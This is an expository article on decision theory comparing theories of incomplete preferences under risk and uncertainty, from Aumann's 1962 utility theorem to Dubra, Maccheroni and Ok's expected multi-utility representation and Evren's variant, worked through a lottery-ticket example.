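# Incomplete preferences under risk and uncertainty: the theories of Aumann, Bewley, Ok, Dubra, Galaabaatar and Karni compared

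## What does it mean to have incomplete preferences over uncertain options?

Expected utility theory, the standard branch of decision theory, gives each possible result of an option a number, called its utility, weights that number by the probability of the result, and ranks options by the total. One of the theory's axioms, completeness, is the assumption that for any two options, a person either prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal in value. A person has incomplete preferences if, for example, she cannot say whether she would rather have $35 or an even chance of $100, and does not think the two are equal either.

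*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of expected utility theory that does not assume preferences are complete. Truman Bewley, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni, Efe Ok, Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, among others, have since developed their own versions. These theories share most of their axioms but arrive at quite different mathematical objects.

### Lotteries, acts and the standard theorem

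A lottery is a list of prizes with known probabilities, such as "$100 with probability one half, otherwise nothing". A sure sum is a lottery with a single prize. A mixture of two lotteries p and r, written λp + (1 − λ)r, is a lottery in which the person plays p with probability λ and r otherwise.

Often people don't know the probabilities of the outcomes they face. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt may have good weather statistics for the region but still has to judge whether they apply to that day. Following Frank Knight (1921), economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of uncertainty when they are not. The theory needs a richer kind of option for uncertainty, called an act. In Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 version, an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world, and the states have no given probabilities.

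Acts can also be mixed state by state, as Hill (2016) sets out in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*. For example, suppose one ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $100 if it does not. Their half-and-half mixture gives an even chance of $100 whether or not it rains, so the unknown chance of rain no longer matters. The Anscombe–Aumann form is convenient because it combines known and unknown chances in the same object, which lets a theorist measure one against the other.

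Write p ≽ q when a person weakly prefers p to q, that is, when she takes p to be at least as good. She strictly prefers p if p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. She is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, p and q are incomparable for her. The standard axioms are then:

- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for any r and any λ above 0 and up to 1. What the two mixtures share makes no difference.
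- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what these axioms amount to. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u on prizes such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

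where p(x) is the probability of prize x under p. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and the utility of $35 is simply the winning chance at which a gamble for $100 is exactly as good, to this person, as $35 in hand.

A parallel result holds for acts under slightly stronger assumptions, chiefly that her ranking of lotteries does not depend on which state occurs. It yields a probability π(s) for each state along with the utility function. She then ranks acts by Σ π(s)U(f(s)), where U(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that act f gives in state s. The probabilities are her own degrees of belief, and her preferences determine them uniquely.

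### A ticket worth somewhere between $25 and $50

Suppose a ticket pays $100 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. Let the utility of x dollars be x^a. If a is 1, every dollar counts the same and the ticket is worth its average payout. With a lower a, each further dollar counts for less than the one before, and the person is averse to risk. The sure sum c that is exactly as good as the ticket solves

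c^a = ½ × 100^a, so that c = 100 × (½)^(1/a).

With a = 1 that is $50, with a = 0.75 about $39.70, and with a = 0.5 it is $25.

Suppose a person has not settled on a value of a. She considers any value from 0.5 to 1 a sensible way to weigh money against risk, and she prefers one option to another only when the ranking is the same at all those values. (A committee whose members have different values of a, and which acts only when they are unanimous, has the same preferences.) She prefers any sure sum above $50 to the ticket, and the ticket to any sure sum below $25. In between, the ranking depends on a. At a = 0.5, a sure $35 has utility 5.9 and the ticket has 5, but at a = 1 they have 35 and 50. The ticket is therefore incomparable for her to $35, and to every other sum strictly between $25 and $50. At exactly $25 or $50, one value of a gives a tie and all the others give the same ranking.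 The theories differ on whether that is enough for a strict preference.

In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) use the width of this range to measure how incomplete a person's tastes are at a given lottery. The width is $25 for the ticket, and it would be zero for someone with complete preferences, whatever her attitude to risk.

This person's preferences also violate the form of the continuity axiom that requires some gamble between $0 and $100 to be exactly as good as $35. No such gamble exists for her, because she cannot rank $35 against any ticket whose chance of winning is between 35 and about 59 percent. Theorists who drop completeness therefore have to restate continuity as well, usually as a condition on limits (if a preference holds all along a converging sequence of options, it also holds at the limit).

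### Why incomparable does not mean equal

A person who can't choose between two options may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable. A small improvement to one option shows which is the case. A person whose a is exactly 1 is indifferent between the ticket and $50, so she prefers $51 to the ticket. The person with the unsettled a cannot rank the ticket against $35, and she cannot rank it against $36 either, although she prefers $36 to $35.

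Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces it to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Its best-known case comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and this remains true if the legal career is made slightly better or worse.

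The argument relies on an easily missed premise, that strict preference carries across indifference. If the person were indifferent between $35 and the ticket, then, since she prefers $36 to $35, she would have to prefer $36 to the ticket. She does not, so she is not indifferent. The premise is a form of transitivity, and van Hees and colleagues prove that the argument is valid exactly when it holds for the three options concerned. Someone who wants to keep completeness can reject this premise instead, and in some cases that looks right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who tastes no difference between neighbouring cups may count each as equal to the next and still prefer the first cup to the last.

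Could the person with the ticket be like the coffee drinker? Logically, yes. Van Hees and colleagues show that every small-improvement case is compatible with a complete ranking that contains no cycle of strict preferences. But the coffee case depends on differences too small to notice, and the ticket case does not. She cannot rank the ticket against $26, and she cannot rank it against $49. Nobody overlooks a difference of $23. A theorist may still insist that she is "indifferent" between the ticket and each of those sums, but the word then no longer means that she finds them equal in value, which is what the standard theory needs it to mean. (The philosopher Ruth Chang draws another conclusion from such cases: that the two options do stand in a positive relation, being "on a par", which is neither better, worse nor equal.)

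Some of the theories start from strict preference alone, so they need a definition of indifference that serves the same purpose as this test. Karni and Vierø, following Galaabaatar and Karni, count two options as indifferent when exactly the same options are strictly preferred to each. The ticket and $35 are not indifferent by this definition, because she prefers $36 to $35 but not to the ticket, and she prefers a ticket with a 51 percent chance to the original ticket but not to $35.

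### Should a person be able to rank everything?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for someone who can say neither which of two alternatives she prefers nor that they are equally desirable. They treated completeness as a question of fact but still assumed it, because their numerical measure of utility depended on it.

Aumann went further and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that all of them describe people inaccurately, but that this one is hard to accept even as a norm. Some of the comparisons it covers are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have an honest view. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but prefers the gamble when the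 odds are reversed. She can decline to name the exact odds at which she would switch without making any obvious mistake.

Karni and Vierø describe a weightier choice that raises the same doubt. A patient must choose between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that offers 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but this only helps a patient who already accepts multiplication as the right way to trade length of life against quality, and she may be unsure about that.

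The patient will end up with one treatment or the other, but whether she therefore prefers the one she takes depends on what a preference is. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without any reference to the mind. On that definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, completeness holds automatically wherever a choice is unavoidable. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice and is distinct from it. On this view, the patient can pick a treatment without having judged it better than the other.

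Defining preference by choice does not make the trouble go away, either. Suppose that on Monday the person has $35 in hand and declines to swap it for the ticket, and on Tuesday she has the ticket and declines to swap it for $36. There is nothing odd in this if she cannot rank the ticket against either sum and sticks with what she has. Read as preferences, though, her choices put $35 above the ticket and the ticket above $36, and she prefers $36 to $35 as anyone would. That is a cycle. The defender of completeness has won the axiom by definition and lost transitivity, unless he says that her tastes changed overnight. (Experimenters who look for indecision in people's choices look for reversals of roughly this kind.)

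The reply is still right that people do choose between options they cannot rank, and that a theory that only calls the options "incomparable" gives them no guidance on how to choose. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, addresses this by dividing the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference, which may leave gaps, and an "implementation theory" about sensible policies for acting when there is a gap.

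Even without completeness, not every pattern of gaps is acceptable. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists add a condition, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. The person with the ticket meets this condition because she could settle on any single a from 0.5 to 1 and have complete preferences that preserve every ranking she already makes. She may never do so, however. Reflection or better information closes some gaps, but others may never close, as when someone tries to say whether the death of one friend or of two acquaintances would be worse.

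### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

In the example so far, the chance of winning was known and the person's attitude to risk was not settled. Now suppose instead that a is fixed at 1, so that she values the ticket at its average payout, but she can say only that the chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The ticket is then worth anything from $40 to $60 to her, so she cannot rank it against $45. An observer would see the same kind of gap in her preferences as before, but it now comes from her uncertainty about the chance of winning.

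The cause of incompleteness matters in practice. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who cannot decide between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to bear. Better health statistics would help only with the first problem. Many people presumably have both problems at once, and then the two interact.

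The theories differ in whether they model unsettled tastes, unsettled beliefs or both. Aumann represents unsettled tastes with a single utility function, while Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* uses a set of utility functions. Bewley represents unsettled beliefs with a set of probability measures. The models of Ok, Ortoleva and Riella and of Galaabaatar and Karni bring tastes and beliefs into one framework, which Karni later used as the basis for his account of random choice.

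## What did Aumann prove, and what does his utility function leave out?

Aumann proved in 1962 that a person who cannot rank every pair of lotteries can still have a utility function. The function matches her ranking wherever she has a preference, but it also ranks the pairs she cannot compare.

### The axioms and the theorem

Aumann's preference relation ≽ is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive, and it satisfies independence. He drops completeness, and he replaces the standard continuity axiom with a weaker requirement. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, and McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, both write it out. For any lotteries p, q and r:

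if αr + (1 − α)q ≻ p for every α above 0 and up to 1, then p ≻ q does not hold.

Theorists call conditions of this kind Archimedean. They exclude preferences in which one consideration is infinitely more important than another. A patient has such preferences if she always prefers the treatment with the better chance of survival, however small the difference, and cares about money only when the chances are equal. Suppose q is a 90 percent chance of survival with no money, p is the same chance with $100, and r is certain survival with no money. Every mixture of r and q gives her more than a 90 percent chance of survival, so she prefers it to p. She also prefers p to q because of the $100, and the condition rules out having both preferences.

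If there are finitely many prizes and the preference satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function u on prizes such that

p ≻ q implies Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x), and
p ∼ q implies Σ p(x)u(x) = Σ q(x)u(x).

Dubra and colleagues named such a function an Aumann utility.

Geometry helps explain why the theorem holds. Because of independence, whether a person prefers lottery p to lottery q depends only on the difference between them, which is the list of changes in probability when q is replaced by p. The difference is an improvement if she prefers p. Adding two improvements, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another improvement, so the improvements form a cone with its tip at zero. Finding a utility function means finding a plane through the tip that has every improvement strictly on one side.

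If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space and only one plane fits, so the standard utility function is unique. Incomplete preferences usually give a narrower cone, so more than one plane fits. For the patient, no plane fits. If money has no weight, p and q tie, although she prefers p. If money has any weight, $100 outweighs a small enough gain in survival.

As McCarthy and colleagues point out, Aumann also stated a stronger condition, which he thought too strong for his purposes. It has the same premise but concludes that q ≽ p. The two conditions differ at the edge of the range in the ticket example. Anyone with a between 0.5 and 1 prefers a mixture of $51 and $50 to the ticket, however small the chance of getting the $51. The stronger condition therefore requires the person with the unsettled a to find a sure $50 at least as good as the ticket. Aumann's weaker condition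 requires only that she not prefer the ticket to the $50, so she may be undecided between them.

Both implications in the theorem go only from preferences to utility. A person's standard utility function determines all her preferences over lotteries. But if an Aumann utility assigns a higher number to p than to q, it follows only that she does not find q at least as good as p. She may prefer p, or she may be unable to compare them.

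### One function for the ticket

One way to get a single function for the person with the unsettled a is to average over all the values she considers. Rescale each utility so that $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, which gives (x/100)^a, and weight all values of a equally. With t = x/100, the average is

v(x) = 2(√t − t) / ln(1/t).

This is an Aumann utility. If p is at least as good as q at every a and better at some, p's average is higher, and if the two tie at every a, their averages are equal. The ticket and a sure sum of about $39.20 both have an average utility of 0.5, so v ranks the ticket above any smaller sure sum and below any larger one.

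The figure of $39.20 depends on the weights. If they decline steadily from a = 0.5 and reach zero at a = 1, so that the more cautious attitudes count for more, the switch comes just below $35. If they instead rise from zero at a = 0.5, the switch comes at about $43.30. A theorist can move the switch as close as he likes to $25 or to $50 by concentrating the weight near one end. All of these functions are consistent with every preference the person has.

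Even the meaning of "equal weights" depends on how one first scales the utilities. With an equal average of the unscaled utilities x^a, the switch comes at about $43.45. The utility of $100 is 100 at a = 1 but only 10 at a = 0.5, so the utilities with a near 1 dominate the average.

The size of the difference in utility does not reveal where the person is undecided. Under v, a sure $45 has a utility of about 0.553 and the ticket has a utility of 0.5, but she cannot rank the two. The utilities of $51 and $50 differ by only 0.009, yet she prefers $51. Therefore, no threshold separates her real preferences from the rankings that the averaging added.

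### The preference cannot be recovered

Majumdar and Sen objected in 1976 that this approach does not characterise the preferences it starts from. Dubra and colleagues make the same point, that one cannot recover the preference relation from its Aumann utility. For example, v is an Aumann utility for the person with the unsettled a, for someone with complete preferences who switches at $39.20, and for someone so undecided that she ranks no two different lotteries. An economist who knew only v could not tell these three people apart.

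Preferences can have such a utility function and still violate the axioms. Suppose someone prefers p to q and q to r but cannot compare p with r. Her preferences are not transitive, yet a function with u(p) > u(q) > u(r) respects both of them. In a case like this, the function rules out only a cycle, in which she would also prefer r to p, because u(r) would then have to exceed u(p). Aumann's theorem therefore shows only that the axioms imply a utility function, whereas the standard theorem also shows the converse.

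This matters most to someone studying indecision. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, observes that a single Aumann utility is of little use for finding which options a person is undecided between or for listing everything she might choose.

The objection is right about description, but Aumann had another use in mind. Anything that maximises an Aumann utility over a menu is undominated, because an option she strictly preferred to it would have a higher utility still. Evren reports that Aumann himself saw this as the main merit of the approach, and adds that it needs only the first of the two implications. (Whether maximising such a function is a good rule for choosing is a further matter.)

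An Aumann utility also proves that a person's preferences meet Jeffrey's condition, since ranking all lotteries by it fills every gap and overturns nothing.

Two Aumann utilities together can show that a person finds two options incomparable, which one alone cannot. If the two utilities rank the options in opposite ways, the person can neither prefer one option nor be indifferent, since both functions would have respected that preference or indifference. The equal weighting puts the ticket above $35, and the weighting that favours caution puts $35 very slightly above the ticket, so she must find them incomparable.

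Other theorists have used Aumann's theorem in their own theories. Herzberg, for example, studies preferences that include prizes of infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, where any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good. He applies the theorem to lotteries over ordinary prizes and then adds the infinite prizes above them in order of importance, so his construction does not require complete preferences.

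### Theorem B and its repair

Maximising an Aumann utility always leads to an undominated option. In Theorem B, Aumann seems to have claimed the converse for menus with flat sides, such as all the mixtures of a few given lotteries. On these menus, every undominated option would maximise some Aumann utility. This reading relies on Evren, who attributes that result to Aumann's 1962 and 1964 papers taken together. The 1964 paper is a short correction in which Aumann announced that Theorem B was false as stated.

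A constructed example shows how the weak Archimedean condition allows the result to fail. The prizes are a piano, a bicycle and a camera, and a blank ticket wins nothing. A person prefers one lottery to another only if the first does not lower the chance of any prize. It must also either raise the chance of the piano, or leave that chance unchanged and raise the chance of the bicycle by more than the chance of the camera. These preferences are odd but satisfy all of Aumann's axioms.

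Now offer her a ticket that wins the bicycle or the camera with equal probability. It raises both chances by the same amount, so she cannot rank it against the blank. Every Aumann utility nevertheless ranks it higher:

- The bicycle has a higher utility than the blank, because she prefers it.
- The camera cannot have a lower utility than the blank. She prefers a near-certain camera with a tiny chance of the piano to the blank, and this remains true however tiny the chance.
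- The average of the two is therefore above the utility of the blank.

On a menu made up of this ticket, the blank and their mixtures, the blank is undominated, but no Aumann utility selects it.

Aumann repaired Theorem B in two ways. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, as with a committee of fixed membership that acts only when unanimous. It also holds if either of two stronger Archimedean conditions from the original paper replaces the weak one. The condition that Aumann had thought too strong removes the problem in the example. She prefers any ticket that favours the bicycle, even slightly, to the blank, so under that condition she must also find the evenly balanced ticket at least as good as the blank, and the blank is no longer undominated. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction.

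The restriction to flat-sided menus also matters. Evren shows that on other menus some undominated lotteries may maximise no Aumann utility, even with finitely many prizes. Suppose two utility functions define the preference, and the pairs of expected utilities on offer fill a disc. The point with the highest expected value of the first utility is undominated. But a weighted sum of the two utilities selects that point only if the second gets no weight, and it then fails to respect some of the person's strict preferences.

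A further one-page correction, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), appeared online. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* describes the mistake only as "a minor error". McCarthy and colleagues independently derive the existence of a utility for finitely many prizes under the stronger Archimedean condition, so that result does not rest on Aumann's text alone.

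### Infinitely many prizes

With n prizes, the cone of improvements lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and Aumann's existence theorem covers every finite n. He also found a preference on an infinite-dimensional space that satisfies his axioms but has no utility. Kannai's *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces* (1963) shows that this can happen even in a space of countable dimension, the smallest infinite case. One such space is the set of lotteries that each involve finitely many prizes from an endless numbered list. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various linear spaces.

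McCarthy and colleagues show that, under the stronger version of the Archimedean condition, every preference on a space of countable dimension has an Aumann utility, so Kannai's example must violate that version. In uncountable dimension, even the stronger version does not guarantee a utility. One of their examples contains an uncountable sequence of options, each strictly better than all that follow. A utility function would have to leave a gap on the number line between each option and its successor, and these gaps would not overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions, so no such function exists.

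There are also uncountably many amounts of money from $0 to $100, but they cause no such problem. Dubra and colleagues prove that an Aumann utility exists for lotteries over any compact set of prizes, such as this range, provided that preferences carry over to the limits of converging sequences. They build it by adding up functions from the set that their theorem supplies. They consider the lesson Aumann drew from his infinite example too pessimistic, partly because the example concerns infinite sequences of numbers and not lotteries.

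### The rule that Aumann did not propose

Aumann's theorem yields a single utility function. It does not imply that a person prefers p to q when p has the higher expected utility under every function in a set, although later summaries, including Nielsen and Rigotti's, credit him with that rule.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had come closer to that idea in the 1940s, when they remarked that a theory without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it. According to Dubra and colleagues, Aumann guessed that von Neumann and Morgenstern meant a mapping from lotteries into a partially ordered space, and commented that "it is not clear to me how this approach can be worked out". Aumann's 1964 correction mentions preferences defined by several linear functions, which may have encouraged the confusion, but he assumed those functions rather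 than deriving them from axioms about preference. Dubra and colleagues derived such functions from axioms four decades later, and described their aim as making precise the idea that Aumann had read into von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark.

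## How do Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent the whole of an incomplete preference?

Dubra and colleagues replaced Aumann's single utility function with a set of functions. A person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. If some functions rank the first lottery higher and others the second, she finds the two incomparable. The set therefore represents both her preferences and the gaps in them.

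The set of utilities differs for the three people who shared the Aumann utility v in the last section. For the person whose a is unsettled, the set contains the functions x^a for all a from 0.5 to 1. For the person with complete preferences who switches at $39.20, it contains only v. For the person who ranks no two different lotteries, it contains every continuous function, because for any two different lotteries some continuous function favours the first and another favours the second.

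### The theorem

The idea of using several utility functions does not depend on risk. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, Ok (2002) represented preferences between sure things by a vector of utilities, provided the preferences were not too incomplete. With lotteries, one can also assume the independence axiom, which makes a much sharper result possible.

The theorem concerns lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes. This means that there is a distance between any two prizes, and that every infinite sequence of prizes has a subsequence that converges to a prize in the space. Any finite set of prizes is compact, and so is the range from $0 to $100. The range of all sums with no upper limit is not compact, because the sequence $1, $2, $3 and so on has no subsequence that converges.

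The preference relation ≽ must be reflexive and transitive, and it must satisfy two further axioms:

- Independence: if p ≽ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for any r and any λ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the sequences pₙ and qₙ converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

A sequence of lotteries converges to a lottery p when, for every continuous function on the prizes, the function's expected value under the lotteries in the sequence converges to its expected value under p. For example, the sure sums $50.10, $50.01, $50.001 and so on converge to a sure $50.

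Dubra and colleagues proved that a reflexive and transitive relation satisfies these two axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u), whichever function u one takes from U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains the limits of its convergent sequences.) Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this one also runs in the other direction: any preference that a set of functions defines in this way satisfies the axioms.

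By the theorem, the person whose a is unsettled strictly prefers $50 to the ticket, because the two have equal expected utility at a = 1 and the $50 has more at every lower value. She also strictly prefers the ticket to $25, because their expected utilities are equal at the lowest value of a and the ticket has more at every higher one. Only the sums strictly between $25 and $50 are incomparable with the ticket.

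### How the proof works

A preference defined by agreement among utility functions satisfies the axioms, because expected utility is linear in probabilities and continuous. The converse is harder to prove, because one starts with a preference and has to find the functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok find them using the cone of improvements from the last section, which is the set of all differences λ(p − q) with p ≽ q and λ > 0.

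They first show that a person can cancel whatever two mixtures have in common. Their independence axiom only allows her to add a common part. Suppose that ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r. Mixing both sides with p, with weight ⅔ on the old lotteries, gives

⅔p + ⅓r ≽ ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r.

Mixing both sides of the original preference with q in the same proportions gives

⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r ≽ ⅔q + ⅓r.

By transitivity, the preference for the p mixture holds with a weight of 2/3 as well as 1/2. Repeating the argument raises the weight to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on towards 1. Continuity then implies p ≽ q.

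So p ≽ q exactly when p − q is in the cone, which is convex. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had made both the cancelling argument and the observation about differences in an unpublished 1998 paper.

The hard step, which uses compactness, is to show that the cone is closed. In a convergent sequence of improvements λₙ(pₙ − qₙ), the lotteries pₙ and qₙ may become more and more alike while λₙ grows without bound. The two lotteries are then identical in the limit, and continuity implies only that a lottery is at least as good as itself.

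To get round this, Dubra and colleagues remove the part that pₙ and qₙ share and rescale what is left. This produces two lotteries rₙ and wₙ with no prizes in common, and the improvement becomes a positive number times rₙ − wₙ. Because rₙ and wₙ do not overlap, they cannot become more alike, so that number has to stay bounded if the sequence is to converge. Compactness of the prize space then guarantees that rₙ and wₙ have subsequences that converge to lotteries r and w. Continuity gives r ≽ w, so the limit of the improvements is itself an improvement. If sums of money had no upper limit, rₙ could shift its probability to larger and larger sums and converge to no lottery at all. (A further technical result, the Krein–Šmulian theorem, extends the conclusion from sequences to the full definition of a closed set.)

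If a person does not weakly prefer p to q, the point p − q lies outside the closed cone. Some plane through the tip of the cone then has the whole cone on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This plane corresponds to a continuous function v on the prizes. No improvement lowers the expected value of v, but replacing q by p does. The set U consists of all continuous functions whose expected value no improvement lowers, so it contains v. Therefore, whenever the person does not weakly prefer p to q, at least one function in U ranks q above p.

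Without transitivity and continuity, the cone need not be convex or closed. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) show in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that a weaker kind of expected utility representation still exists in that case.

### Different sets, same preference

A standard utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. Dubra and colleagues extend this result to sets of utility functions using a collection they write as ⟨U⟩. It contains every function made by multiplying functions in U by nonnegative numbers, adding the results and adding any constant, together with all limits of such functions. Two sets U and V represent the same preference if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, and ⟨U⟩ is the largest set that represents that preference. If U contains just one function, this reduces to the standard result.

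Rescaling each function separately does not change the preference they represent, and neither does adding or removing averages or limits of the functions that remain. The person with the unsettled a could add v to her functions, because v is an average of them. She could also drop a = 0.5 and keep every value above it, because x^0.5 is a limit of the functions that remain.

The two extremes, a = 0.5 and a = 1, are enough to compare any lottery with a sure sum. A lottery's equivalent sure sum rises with a, so the extremes always fix the ends of the range, here $25 and $50. They are not always enough to compare two lotteries, which can differ in a way that shows only at intermediate values of a. Suppose lottery A pays $100 with probability 1/9 and $6.25 otherwise, and lottery B pays $25 with probability 0.65 and nothing otherwise.

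| Value of a | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| 0.75 | 7.03 | 7.27 |
| 1 | 16.67 | 16.25 |

Someone who considers only the two extremes prefers A to B, while the person who considers the whole range cannot rank them. They give identical answers whenever one of the options is a sure sum, so an experimenter who measured only the range of equivalent sums for each lottery would conclude that their preferences are the same. But x^0.75 is not a combination of √x, x and a constant, so the uniqueness theorem implies that the two people must differ on some comparison between lotteries.

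The theorem does not determine the relative importance of the functions. Multiplying the function for a = 1 by a thousand changes no preference, so the set of functions does not show how much a gain at one value of a counts against a loss at another. The theorem also does not assign probabilities to the functions. Anyone who wants to average the functions or draw one at random has to get the weights from another source.

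### Dominance as agreement among utility functions

Economists were already using a well-known incomplete ranking of this kind, first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery p dominates q if, for every sum of money, p gives at least as high a chance of receiving that sum or more. For example, a ticket with a 51 percent chance of $100 dominates one with a 50 percent chance. By a standard result, p dominates q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls as money increases. Dominance is therefore the multi-utility preference of someone whose set of utility functions consists of all such continuous functions.

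A person who relied on dominance alone could not compare the original ticket with any sure sum strictly between $0 and $100. A utility function that rises steeply near $0 ranks even a small sure sum above the ticket, and one that rises steeply near $100 ranks the ticket above even $99. If she kept only the functions that also show no liking for risk, meaning that their slope never increases, she would prefer $50 or more to the ticket, and only sums between $0 and $50 would remain incomparable with it. Keeping only the functions x^a with a from 0.5 to 1, which are among these, would narrow the range to between $25 and $50.

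A smaller set of utility functions always gives at least as many preferences. Leonetti and Principi (2025), in *Representations of cones and applications to decision theory*, prove the general geometric fact behind this, that each closed convex cone of improvements corresponds to exactly one closed convex cone of utilities and that enlarging either cone shrinks the other.

For lotteries over money, Dubra and colleagues add the axiom that a person strictly prefers p to q whenever p dominates q and the two differ. Then no function in the representing set ever falls as the sum increases, and for any two sums at least one function is higher at the larger sum. A single function may still be flat in places. For example, the set could consist of one function that counts only the first $50 of a prize and another that counts only the amount above $50. Together they yield a strict preference for more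 money over less, although each is flat over some range.

The theorem is useful even when someone can rank all lotteries but her preferences violate independence. If we keep only the rankings that still hold whenever both lotteries are mixed in the same way with a third, the remaining rankings satisfy independence but are usually incomplete. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Supplement to “Caution and Reference Effects”*, derive a set of utility functions for these remaining rankings. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) reports an interpretation in which a multi-utility ranking contains the comparisons a person is confident about, and her full preferences may extend it.

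### Strict preferences that a function misses

At a = 1, the ticket and $50 have the same expected utility, yet the person whose a is unsettled strictly prefers the $50. The function for a = 1 belongs to her set, but it is not an Aumann utility because it does not reflect this strict preference.

The functions with a between 0.5 and 1 have the same defect. If lottery B's chance of paying $25 falls from 65 to about 62.85 percent, A is better than B at every value of a except 0.75, where they tie. She then strictly prefers A, but x^0.75 does not rank A higher. One can construct a similar pair of lotteries for any a from 0.5 to 1, so none of the functions x^a is an Aumann utility for her.

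A suitable sum of the functions is one, however, and this is how Dubra and colleagues recover Aumann's result. They choose a list of functions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on from U that comes arbitrarily close to every function in U. Such a list exists because the prize space is compact. They then define

w = Σ 2⁻ⁿ vₙ / (‖vₙ‖ + 1),

where ‖vₙ‖ is the largest absolute value that vₙ takes. The division prevents functions with large values from making the sum infinite. If p and q are indifferent, every term has the same expected value under both. If p is strictly preferred, no term is lower under p, and some function in U is strictly higher. A function on the list that is close enough to it must also be strictly higher, so w ranks p above q. In the ticket example, the list could consist of x^a for every fraction a between 0.5 and 1.

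Evren proves that if the set is also compact, its functions cannot all be Aumann utilities unless the person can rank everything or has no strict preferences. In the ticket example, continuity implies that there is a lowest sum she finds at least as good as the ticket. That sum is $50, and she strictly prefers it to the ticket. If the set were compact and every function in it ranked $50 above the ticket, $50 would beat the ticket by at least some fixed margin under all of them. A slightly smaller sum would then also beat the ticket, so $50 would not be the lowest. The general argument uses a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971.

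Two repairs are possible, and each gives up something different. Evren changes how the utility functions determine the preference. In his representation, a person strictly prefers p to q when p has a strictly higher expected utility under every function in a compact set, and she is indifferent when the two tie under every function. His main continuity axiom also differs, in that a strict preference for p over q must remain after any sufficiently small change in either lottery. Under another axiom, she is indifferent between p and q if lotteries strictly better than q and lotteries strictly worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p. The set of functions is unique up to averages and limits once one fixes the utilities of two lotteries, one strictly preferred to the other.

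Under Evren's rule, the person with the unsettled a can no longer rank $50 against the ticket, because the two tie at a = 1, even though $50 is better at every other value of a. Evren acknowledges that this is a drawback if the theory is meant to describe how people ought to judge, but he accepts it because his representation makes it easier to calculate what a person might choose. For the ticket, his rule differs from Dubra and colleagues' only at $25 and $50, and no experiment with even a small margin of error could detect the difference.

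Evren also interprets the functions differently. He compares those of Dubra and colleagues to the members of a coalition, which can act on a proposal that benefits some members and leaves the others as they were. In his own theory, each function describes a way the person might actually choose. On his account, someone might therefore follow the function for a = 1 and take the ticket when $50 is on offer, whereas on Dubra and colleagues' account she would not.

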